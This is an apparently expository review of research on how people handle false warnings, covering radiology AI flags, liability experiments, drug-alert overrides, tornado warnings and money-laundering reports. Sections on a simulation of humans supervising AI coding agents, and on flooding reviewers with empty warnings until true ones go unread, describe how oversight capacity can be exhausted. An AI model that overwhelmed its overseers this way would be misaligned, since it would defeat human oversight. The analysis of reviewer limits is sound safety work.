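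Having the AI's advice at all made a much bigger difference. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people working alone got 4 percent of the misleading samples wrong, while those with AI advice got 32 to 35 percent wrong. On this evidence, people mostly follow the AI, whether it gives a warning or an all-clear.

### Experts can also trust AI too little

Radiologists sometimes give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various diseases were. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists adjusted their judgments towards the AI's estimates, but less than its accuracy warranted. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues call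 this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

The AI in this experiment gave probabilities instead of issuing warnings, and the main results do not separate alarming estimates from reassuring ones. Automation neglect could therefore lead a radiologist to dismiss a true warning or to ignore a correct all-clear. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that experts accept whatever an AI outputs.

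Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, which could make false warnings more convincing. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. A radiologist notices the shadow, and the AI flags the patient because of the same shadow. The chance of disease is still about 4 percent, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will put it at about 14 percent.

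A radiologist can therefore trust AI too little in general and still too readily accept a false warning that matches their own suspicion. The AI's help was most useful when the radiologists were uncertain and tended to do harm when they were confident. It also improved their judgements when the AI assigned its answer a very high probability and worsened them when it did not.

### What a mistake costs the reviewer

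Reviewers may also accept doubtful warnings to protect themselves, since a miss may be worse for them, relative to a false alarm, than it is for their organisation. Suppose a hospital considers a missed aneurysm 50 times as bad as a needless scan. A miss may be just as serious for the radiologist, who could be sued, but the radiologist might bear only a tenth of the burden of a needless scan. For the radiologist, a miss is then 500 times as bad as a needless scan, and the probability of an aneurysm that justifies ordering a scan falls from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

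The hospital and the radiologist disagree only about flags between these two thresholds. If 1,000 of these flags each have a 1 percent chance of being true, following them all up prevents about 10 misses but leads to about 990 needless scans. For the hospital, 10 misses are as bad as 500 needless scans, so it would be better off if the radiologist ignored these flags, even though the radiologist is much safer following them up.

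The ratio of 500 is only an illustration, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI flag can increase a doctor's legal risk from a miss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one such experiment, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, the patient's injury was the same in every version, but the share of participants who sided with the patient varied. It was just over 56 percent when the account did not mention AI, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

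Jurors were more forgiving when they knew that the AI made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half of the jurors sided with the patient. Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong lowered that share to a third. According to Brown University, Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's routine affects how people judge the radiologist's mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the results, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged and a radiologist had wrongly cleared. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and others read that the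 radiologist had also looked at it beforehand without AI. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (75 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist had looked twice.

The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions, but the first reading seems to have persuaded some jurors that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. A hospital could therefore make it safer for doctors to dismiss a doubtful flag by changing the order in which they work, although a second reading takes time.

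These experiments measure only part of the imbalance. If a doctor's loss from a miss is proportional to the chance of losing in court, an increase in that chance from 50 to 75 percent raises the loss by half. A miss that was 50 times as bad for the doctor as a needless scan would become 75 times as bad, and the threshold would fall only from about 2 percent to 1.3 percent. The ratio could approach 500 only if a needless scan mattered very little to the doctor. Neither experiment tested how jurors judge a doctor who accepted a false flag, perhaps injuring the patient with an unnecessary procedure.

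Blame may also depend on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked members of the American public to rate, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was in a case where the patient later came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, accepting its advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the scores were about equal, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting.

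German doctors, whose colleagues advise the courts in such cases, also thought it more reasonable to accept the standard recommendation than to reject it. Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment advice rather than warnings. But if the same pattern holds for warnings, a doctor who accepts a flag will have more legal protection when it calls for a familiar precaution, such as another scan, than when it calls for something unusual.

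According to *Radiologist burnout*, 52 percent of breast radiologists who answered a survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, so a flag that a radiologist dismissed could later become evidence. In the Penn State article, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the juror experiments, said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

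It is less clear how much these worries change what doctors do. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study mentioned legal risk, yet the six more experienced readers recommended 15 MRI scans for the falsely marked sites without AI and 15 with it. Nobody could sue them over an anonymous scan in an experiment, so they may well be more cautious at work. The two radiologists may also have overestimated how much the fear of a lawsuit affects them.

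*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), offers a way to understand such behaviour. In their model, a recommendation can change a person's preferences as well as their beliefs, because going against it brings an added penalty. For example, a judge might fear criticism for releasing someone whom an algorithm had rated as dangerous. People then follow the recommendation more often than its accuracy justifies, even if they know exactly how accurate it is. The juror experiments fit this model, since the AI's flag increased the blame for a miss without making the miss any worse for the patient.

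Accepting a warning is not always in a reviewer's own interest. Software maintainers, for instance, spend their own time on false reports, so they may require more evidence than their organisation would like.

### Evidence from child welfare, courts and face recognition

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a real child-protection hotline where an algorithm gave workers a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overruling them required a supervisor's approval. They could compare each score with what the caller had told them, which gave them a way to notice errors.

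Judges also follow risk scores selectively. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the use of scores that predict reoffending in criminal sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, so they responded to both warnings and reassurance. But they tended to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A judge who overrules a high score may still believe it but consider youth a reason for mercy.

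In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. If an algorithm is searching for a wanted person, a match like this is a warning. Without seeing the algorithm's verdict, the volunteers rejected between 79 and 91 percent of the false matches, depending on how strict the algorithm's settings were.

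They also rejected about a third of the true matches, so they leaned towards dismissing matches. The test may partly explain this, since nine of the 12 pairs each person saw showed different people. Real reviewers also usually know what the algorithm decided about each pair, but the volunteers did not. Edakoth and colleagues note that knowing this could make reviewers less likely to catch the algorithm's errors.

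### When acceptance is most likely

Whether reviewers accept a false warning depends most on how easily they can tell it from a true one. Second readers of mammograms rejected most false flags on coarse calcium deposits but few on masses, and the hotline workers had other information to check the scores against. A reviewer who has nothing to compare a warning with, or no time to do so, is much less able to recognize a false one.

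When a source becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can be harder to catch. In the face recognition experiment, stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones paired people who looked more alike. The volunteers' sensitivity (d') fell from 1.81 for errors at the loosest settings to 1.24 at the strictest, and the share of false matches they accepted rose from under 9 percent to 21 percent. A monitor that filters out its obvious mistakes may similarly leave reviewers with a few very convincing false warnings.

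Experience helped in the aneurysm study, where the neuroradiologists did not become more suspicious of the falsely marked sites. They knew what harmless vessel loops look like, but that knowledge may not carry over to an unfamiliar task. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat invented patients with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 105 doctors, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had.

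The doctors saw each of the 60 patients' outcomes immediately after deciding whether to treat them, yet they struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug did not work at all. The labels were not warnings, but the result suggests that professional training and immediate feedback may not be enough for people to recognize that a source is consistently wrong.

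One possible reason, which Vinas and colleagues discuss, is that people who act on a label limit what they can learn about it. A doctor who gives the drug mainly to the "highly sensitive" patients sees most of its successes in that group. Acting on a false warning can similarly hide the error. A reviewer who closes a flagged account may never learn that its owner did nothing wrong, although a radiologist who orders a follow-up scan will usually find out whether the flag was right.

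## What happens when warnings arrive in large numbers?

People who accept false warnings in experiments usually see no more than a few dozen cases. Doctors who prescribe drugs on a computer can see warnings all day, and they dismiss most of them. The software checks each new prescription against the patient's record and interrupts with an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy, a risky combination of drugs or an excessive dose. The doctor can then change the prescription or *override* the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. The *override rate* is the share of alerts that doctors override.

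### Where the figures come from

Articles about drug-safety alerts often state that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of them. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and co-authors, but some articles credit it to other researchers. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025), for example, credits it to Phansalkar and colleagues.

Each end of the range comes from a single study. In *Improving allergy alerting in a computerized physician order entry system* (2000), Abookire, Teich and colleagues followed one system for five years. The override rate for definite allergy alerts rose from 49 to 73 percent, so the bottom of the range is the rate at the start of that study. The 96 percent comes from *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), by Weingart and colleagues, and is the override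 rate for medium-severity interaction alerts at five primary care practices. Doctors there overrode 89 percent of the most severe interaction alerts and 85 percent of the least severe, so the severity label seems to have made little difference.

The range also leaves out some lower figures. In one system that van der Sijs reviewed, doctors overrode only 27 percent of alerts about serious overdoses.

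More recent measurements are similar or higher. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8 percent. The most extreme figure is from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Doctors and other prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital accepted 1,074 of 101,492 allergy alerts during 2023, about one in 95.

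### An override can be the right decision

Doctors can be right to override an alert, so a high override rate does not prove that they have stopped paying attention. In Birmingham, 70 percent of the alerts were about a drug the patient had already received, usually after the allergy went on record. A doctor who knows that the patient tolerated the drug last month has good reason to prescribe it again. Weingart's reviewers considered 36.5 percent of the alerts inappropriate, and they agreed with 95.6 percent of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts.

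Harm after an override also seems to be uncommon. In three studies that van der Sijs cites, adverse events followed between 2.3 and 6 percent of overrides. Two of those studies checked whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one study and none in the other. If 0.8 percent is typical, the threshold formula favours accepting all these alerts only if a preventable adverse event is more than 124 times as bad as a needless change of prescription. A needless change can also harm the patient, because the replacement drug may be worse.

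A dangerous situation can look the same as a safe one when judged by override rates. Poly and colleagues list results from Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing, in which experts judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The last column of the table shows the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides the experts considered inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
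|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Dose advice for kidney patients | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but experts judged the overrides wrong about eleven times as often for kidney alerts. Such judgments depend heavily on the experts and their criteria. Across the studies in Poly's review, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent.

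An overall override rate can also hide considerable skill. Van der Sijs describes a system that warned about doses for patients with kidney problems. Doctors overrode 68 percent of all its alerts but only 48 percent of the correct ones. Since about 39 percent of the alerts were false, the doctors must have overridden nearly all of those. Accepting about half of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones gives a d' of roughly 2.4 and a criterion of about +1.1, which means the doctors could tell true alerts from false ones quite well but needed strong evidence before changing a prescription.

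### What would measure fatigue

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. It recommends measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital would have to judge a sample of responses when it introduces an alert and again later. If doctors accepted 60 percent of the alerts that mattered in the first month and 30 percent a year later, that would indicate a problem, even if the overall override rate barely changed.

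In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) also distinguish overrides from fatigue. Besides overrides, they consider whether an alert was relevant, whether it reached the right person, whether that person could act on it, and what happened afterwards.

Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when people override every kind of alert at a similar rate. The system in which doctors overrode only 27 percent of serious overdose alerts does not fit that pattern, because they overrode 93 percent of minor interaction alerts. Birmingham fits much better, since prescribers there overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 percent of the others. They also overrode 98.8 percent of alerts when the hospital had no record of giving the patient the drug before,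 so known tolerance cannot explain the overall rate.

Physicians in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues informally that they often knew when an alert was coming and chose a meaningless override reason, such as the default option. The researchers consider such automatic responses a possible explanation for their results. But nine in ten alerts were about a drug other than the one on the patient's allergy list, so most may have been false even for patients who had never taken the drug in the alert.

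Alerts can still be useful when doctors override most of them, because a doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten still reconsiders one in ten of the flagged prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported that alerts improved prescribing.

### Repetition

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and many described habituation to alerts. They had read the alerts carefully at first, then learned to recognise them by colour or title and click them away. Some became more careful after a mistake, but the old habit tended to return once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

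Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used health records to examine whether doctors ignore alerts because they have too much to do and too many alerts to sort through, or because they become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. The likelihood that a doctor accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10 percent with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload itself had no clear effect, and doctors did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time.

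Time alone also made little difference to acceptance rates in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. These alerts warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted between 60 and 66 percent of them each year from 2020 to 2024. Doctors received only 2,361 alerts over those years, so most of them probably saw few.

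Habituation to repeated alerts is hard to distinguish from learning, because an alert that keeps appearing for the same patient has often already proved wrong. In Weingart's study, the odds that a doctor would override an alert were almost 18 times as high for a renewed prescription as for a new one. Doctors may have become habituated, but they could equally have been responding sensibly to patients who had taken the drug for years without trouble.

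### False alarms and trust

The *cry-wolf effect* is a loss of trust caused by false alarms. It differs from habituation, which can happen with true warnings too. The cry-wolf effect should also weaken if the source becomes more accurate and people notice.

Some people respond to an unreliable alarm about as often as it is right, which is called *probability matching*. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. Most of the others responded to every alarm or to none.

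Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate at which they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and each response to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while each missed true alarm does 10. Responding to every alarm does 75 units of harm. Responding to 25 at random means responding to about 19 false alarms and missing about 19 true ones, which does about 206 units. If the two errors were equally bad, ignoring every alarm would be best, with 25 units of harm compared with about 38 for matching.

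Doctors do not seem to match probabilities in this way. Weingart's reviewers considered 63.5 percent of the alerts appropriate, but doctors accepted only about one in ten. However, the comparison depends on what counts as a true alert. An alert can be correct that two drugs interact even when the prescription is still the best choice, so doctors may be responding to the much smaller share of alerts that call for a change.

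Frequent false alarms do not always make people less responsive to true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. About 47 percent of the alerts at five American control centres were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, which may let them judge each alert without relying on how accurate the system has been in the past.

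Doctors can also lose respect for warnings that serve someone other than the patient. In the hospital survey in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, the second most disliked alert was a notice that a long list of drugs would reduce the hospital's reimbursement.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are not followed by a tornado. This share, the *false-alarm ratio*, varies from place to place, so researchers can compare how the public responds to warnings in areas with higher and lower ratios.

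*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 caused more deaths and injuries where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths, after adjustment for other differences. Casualty figures are better evidence of how people behave in a real emergency than questionnaire answers, but they do not show whether people ignored the warnings. In interviews for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015), residents of counties with a higher ratio were less likely to have taken protective action.

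Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents would protect themselves. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

The studies also disagree about whether people know how accurate their local warnings are. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) found that people's impressions followed the real record. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond. Neither Trainor and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues found a link between the actual false alarm ratio and what people believed it to be. If residents don't know the ratio, it is unclear how it could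 reduce their trust, so the pattern Trainor and colleagues observed may have another cause. The evidence suggests that false alarms may reduce the public's response somewhat, but that the effect is far smaller than the override rates in hospitals.

People also may not consider a tornado warning false just because no tornado touched down. Trainor and colleagues found that the public defined false alarms in widely different ways. A violent storm that passes nearby can make a warning seem justified, while a doctor who has prescribed the same safe drug ten times has much clearer evidence that an alert about it was wrong.

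### Rare problems

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can occur without any warnings. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

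Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, observed a similar change in radiologists. They used mammograms of 758 women from an ordinary Swedish screening programme, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years of the examination. The original radiologists had flagged 34 percent of these examinations. When three radiologists read the same images as a set, without AI, they flagged 59 percent. The share of cancers flagged rose from 64 to 84 percent, but the share of healthy women flagged rose from 4 to 33 percent.

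In signal detection terms, the criterion moved from about +0.7 to −0.3, so the readers in the study needed much less evidence to flag an examination. They were also worse at distinguishing cancer from its absence, with a d' of 1.4 instead of 2.0. Prevalence is unlikely to explain the lower d', because the study differed in other ways. It used different radiologists, who did not have the women's earlier images, biopsy history or reported symptoms. Their decisions would not lead to anyone being called back for tests, so false alarms may have seemed less serious. They were not supposed to know how common cancer was in the set, but two of the three had co-written the study.

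A better-controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

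Some of this extra strictness is justified. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a reader who gives missed cancers and false alarms the same relative weight in both settings should require about 166 times as much evidence in ordinary screening, if 0.6 percent of the women have cancer, as in a set that is half cancers. The two criteria in the Swedish study correspond to only about a sixfold difference in required evidence, so the original radiologists were not obviously too reluctant to flag cancers, even though they missed more of them.

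For someone who reviews flags, prevalence is the share of flags that are true. If a monitor begins to raise ten times as many false flags, true ones become a smaller share of the reviewer's queue, and the reviewer may start to miss them even without being tired or distrustful. More flags would not have this effect if the share of true ones stayed the same.

### How much review one person can do

Even a reviewer who trusts every warning can examine only a limited number carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how this limit affects people who supervise AI coding agents. A program scores each action an agent proposes and either lets it run or escalates it to a human reviewer. Turan treats allowing the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. When the simulation ignores reviewer fatigue, the best policy by this measure is to escalate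 almost everything.

Turan then assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity, C, and becomes less reliable after that:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

The simulation used 125 actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 reviews, and a fifth after 65. The table shows the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

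| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe in each case because every extra review made the reviewer less reliable in later ones. Suppose a fresh reviewer receives one extra action, and 40 later reviews fall in the range where reliability is declining. Each of those 40 reviews becomes 2 percentage points less reliable. If half of them concern dangerous actions, the reviewer will catch 0.4 fewer dangerous actions on average, so the extra review is worthwhile only if the extra action has more than a 40 percent chance of being dangerous.

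Turan assumed the fatigue in this model and did not measure it in people. The safest rates of 64 to 72 percent depend on the assumed decline in reliability and on a small set of deliberately difficult actions, so they are not targets for a real team. The formula also leaves out recovery, and a team that took breaks or shared the work could review more before its reliability fell. However, real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. In ordinary use, far fewer than two-thirds of actions would be dangerous, and the model does not include the resulting prevalence effect.

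### Why reviewers accept some warnings and dismiss others

The same doctor could reasonably override a dozen drug alerts and order a scan because of one doubtful AI flag on the same day, partly because the drug alerts are easier to dismiss. Overriding a drug alert may take one click, while accepting it means finding another treatment. For a radiologist, ordering a follow-up scan can be easier than being sure that a marked spot is harmless.

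*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of a warning that was hard to dismiss. The alert almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent under the hospital's usual practice, although making the warning harder to dismiss did not make it more accurate. Four patients who needed treatment immediately had to wait for it, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

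Fear of blame probably also affects whether doctors heed a warning. Mock jurors were more willing to blame a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag, whereas few overridden drug alerts lead to harm that anyone could trace to them. Doctors can also enter an excuse in the software, and the most common reason for overriding an alert in Birmingham was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". This explanation is an inference, because the studies of drug alerts did not vary how likely doctors were to face blame.

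There is better evidence that reviewers respond to whether similar warnings have been right before. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97 percent lower if the patient had already received the drug. Within a single type of warning, the gene-based painkiller alerts, doctors accepted 40 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's counts imply that they accepted 96 percent when the patient had not. A source whose warnings are rare and usually true may therefore keep its readers' attention, and those readers will also trust its occasional false warning.

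## How can false warnings be turned against the people who review them?

A reviewer can judge a source's next warning by its past accuracy as long as the source has no reason to change what it sends. Many sources do have a reason, because they gain when someone accepts a warning, or simply from sending one. How informative a warning is then depends on how much the source loses by sending a false one.

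### When a warning is cheap to fake

Suppose a company runs a *bug bounty*, paying $1,000 for each report of a security flaw in its software. People who have found a real flaw will send reports, but people who have found nothing may send them too. If the company mistakenly pays for one invented report in 200, an invented report earns $5 on average. When a convincing report takes a day of skilled work, almost nobody will write a false one for $5, so a convincing report is good evidence that its writer found something. It becomes weaker evidence when a chatbot can write one in a minute, because people who have found nothing can then easily send convincing reports too.

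More generally, a false warning is worth sending when

a × G > C

where a is the probability that the reviewer accepts it, G is what the source gains from acceptance, and C is what the warning costs the source, including any penalty for being wrong. If the source gains from acceptance whether or not anything is wrong, the form of a warning carries information only if a false one costs more than a true one, in work, penalties or lost reputation. A source that wants the same outcome as the reviewer is different, because it has no reason to send a warning it knows to be false. A precautionary default pushes a towards 1, which makes false warnings more attractive to everyone else.

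AI can make warnings far cheaper to produce without making them much cheaper to check. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote an estimate from the firm Contrast Security for an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At 30 minutes per finding, the engineers' time to review them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

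### What a source can gain

As described earlier, a source can gain from false warnings when reviewers accept them or when the warnings exhaust reviewers' attention. Acceptance can bring a payment, the removal of a competitor's product or a delay while someone investigates. A source can also escape blame by warning about everything, because it can then show that it warned about whatever goes wrong.

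Product warnings illustrate this last gain. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, points out that a manufacturer can be sued for omitting a warning, while superfluous warnings have no easily identifiable victim. Customers respond by ignoring the warnings and accepting contracts without reading them. Takáts suspects something similar has happened to the annual reports of large American companies, which grew from an average of 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

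A reviewer who dismisses doubtful warnings discourages people who send false ones for money, but helps anyone who wants a true warning to go unread. The dismissals make no difference to a source that only wants to be on record as having given a warning.

### Flooding the 10,000-item example

In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 items were bad, and a monitor raised 45 true flags and about 498 false ones. The reviewers did best to accept every flag because 8.3 percent were true, which was above the threshold of about 2 percent. Now suppose that someone adds empty warnings that the reviewers cannot distinguish from the monitor's flags. The table counts each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 50, as before.

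| Empty warnings added | Share of warnings that are true | Total cost of accepting everything | Total cost of dismissing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 748 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 1,748 | 2,500 |
| 1,750 | 2.0% | 2,498 | 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 1.3% | 3,748 | 2,500 |

The best policy is to accept every warning until there are about 1,750 empty ones, and to dismiss every warning beyond that point. With 3,000 empty warnings, the reviewers therefore lose all 45 true ones. Much of the harm comes earlier, because even at 1,750, when accepting every warning is still best, the reviewers are hardly better off than with no monitor.

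A single source that wanted its warnings accepted would have a reason to stop sending false ones before reviewers gave up on its warnings. Unconnected sources don't have the same reason to stop, because each gets the full benefit of its own false warning while all of them, including the honest ones, share the loss of credibility.

Checking can prevent the switch if the loss from each check is small. In the earlier example, a perfect check carries a tenth of the loss of a false alarm, so checking all 3,543 warnings would lose about 354 units. The five bad items that the monitor never flagged add 250, for a total of about 604, far less than the loss from dismissing everything. It would take about 22,000 empty warnings to make checking pointless.

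However, the reviewers also need enough time. If they can check only 500 warnings, chosen at random, they will find about 41 of the 45 true ones before the flood and about six after it. After the flood, they miss almost as many true warnings as if they had dismissed everything, even though they are still willing to take each warning seriously.

### Honest banks that report too much

Warnings can lose their value in the same way even when every source is honest. Takáts showed this with a model of how banks report possible money laundering. In the United States, banks send *suspicious activity reports* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and investigators use them to find suspects. A bank can face a fine for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The innocent customers reported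 have included Bob Dole, a former Senate leader and presidential candidate.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a signal that is either high or low. Laundering is likelier after a high signal but possible after a low one. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey how suspicious the transaction looked. Filing makes sense for the bank even after a low signal if

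probability of laundering × probability that the government discovers it × fine > cost of filing

For example, suppose a transaction with a low signal has a one in 1,000 chance of being laundering, the government would discover one unreported case in 100, and a report costs $100 to file. The bank should then report every transaction if the fine is above $10 million. (Real fines often punish failures across many transactions, so their size is not directly comparable.)

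Takáts finds that the result depends on the size of the fine. If the fine is low, the bank does not monitor and reports nothing. In a middle range, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals, which is what the government wants. If the fine is higher, the bank reports everything, so the government learns nothing from the fact that a report was filed. The government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would without fines, yet the bank has spent money on monitoring and filing.

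If reports are too cheap, any fine heavy enough to make a bank monitor transactions will also make it report everything. If 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time, this happens when monitoring a transaction costs more than about eight times as much as filing a report. Takáts expected technology to reduce the cost of reporting and proposed charging banks a fee for each report. The fee would discourage banks from filing reports they did not believe in, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

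The model also implies that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government will investigate more harmful crimes more thoroughly and discover more unreported cases, so the same fine will put more pressure on banks to report. A legislator who responds to a grave danger by raising the fine for missed warnings may therefore get warnings that are less useful.

American data from around 2000 fit the model. The fines FinCEN imposed for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN expressed concern that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutions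 can decline for many reasons, including a change in prosecutors' priorities, so these trends do not establish that excessive reporting caused the decline.

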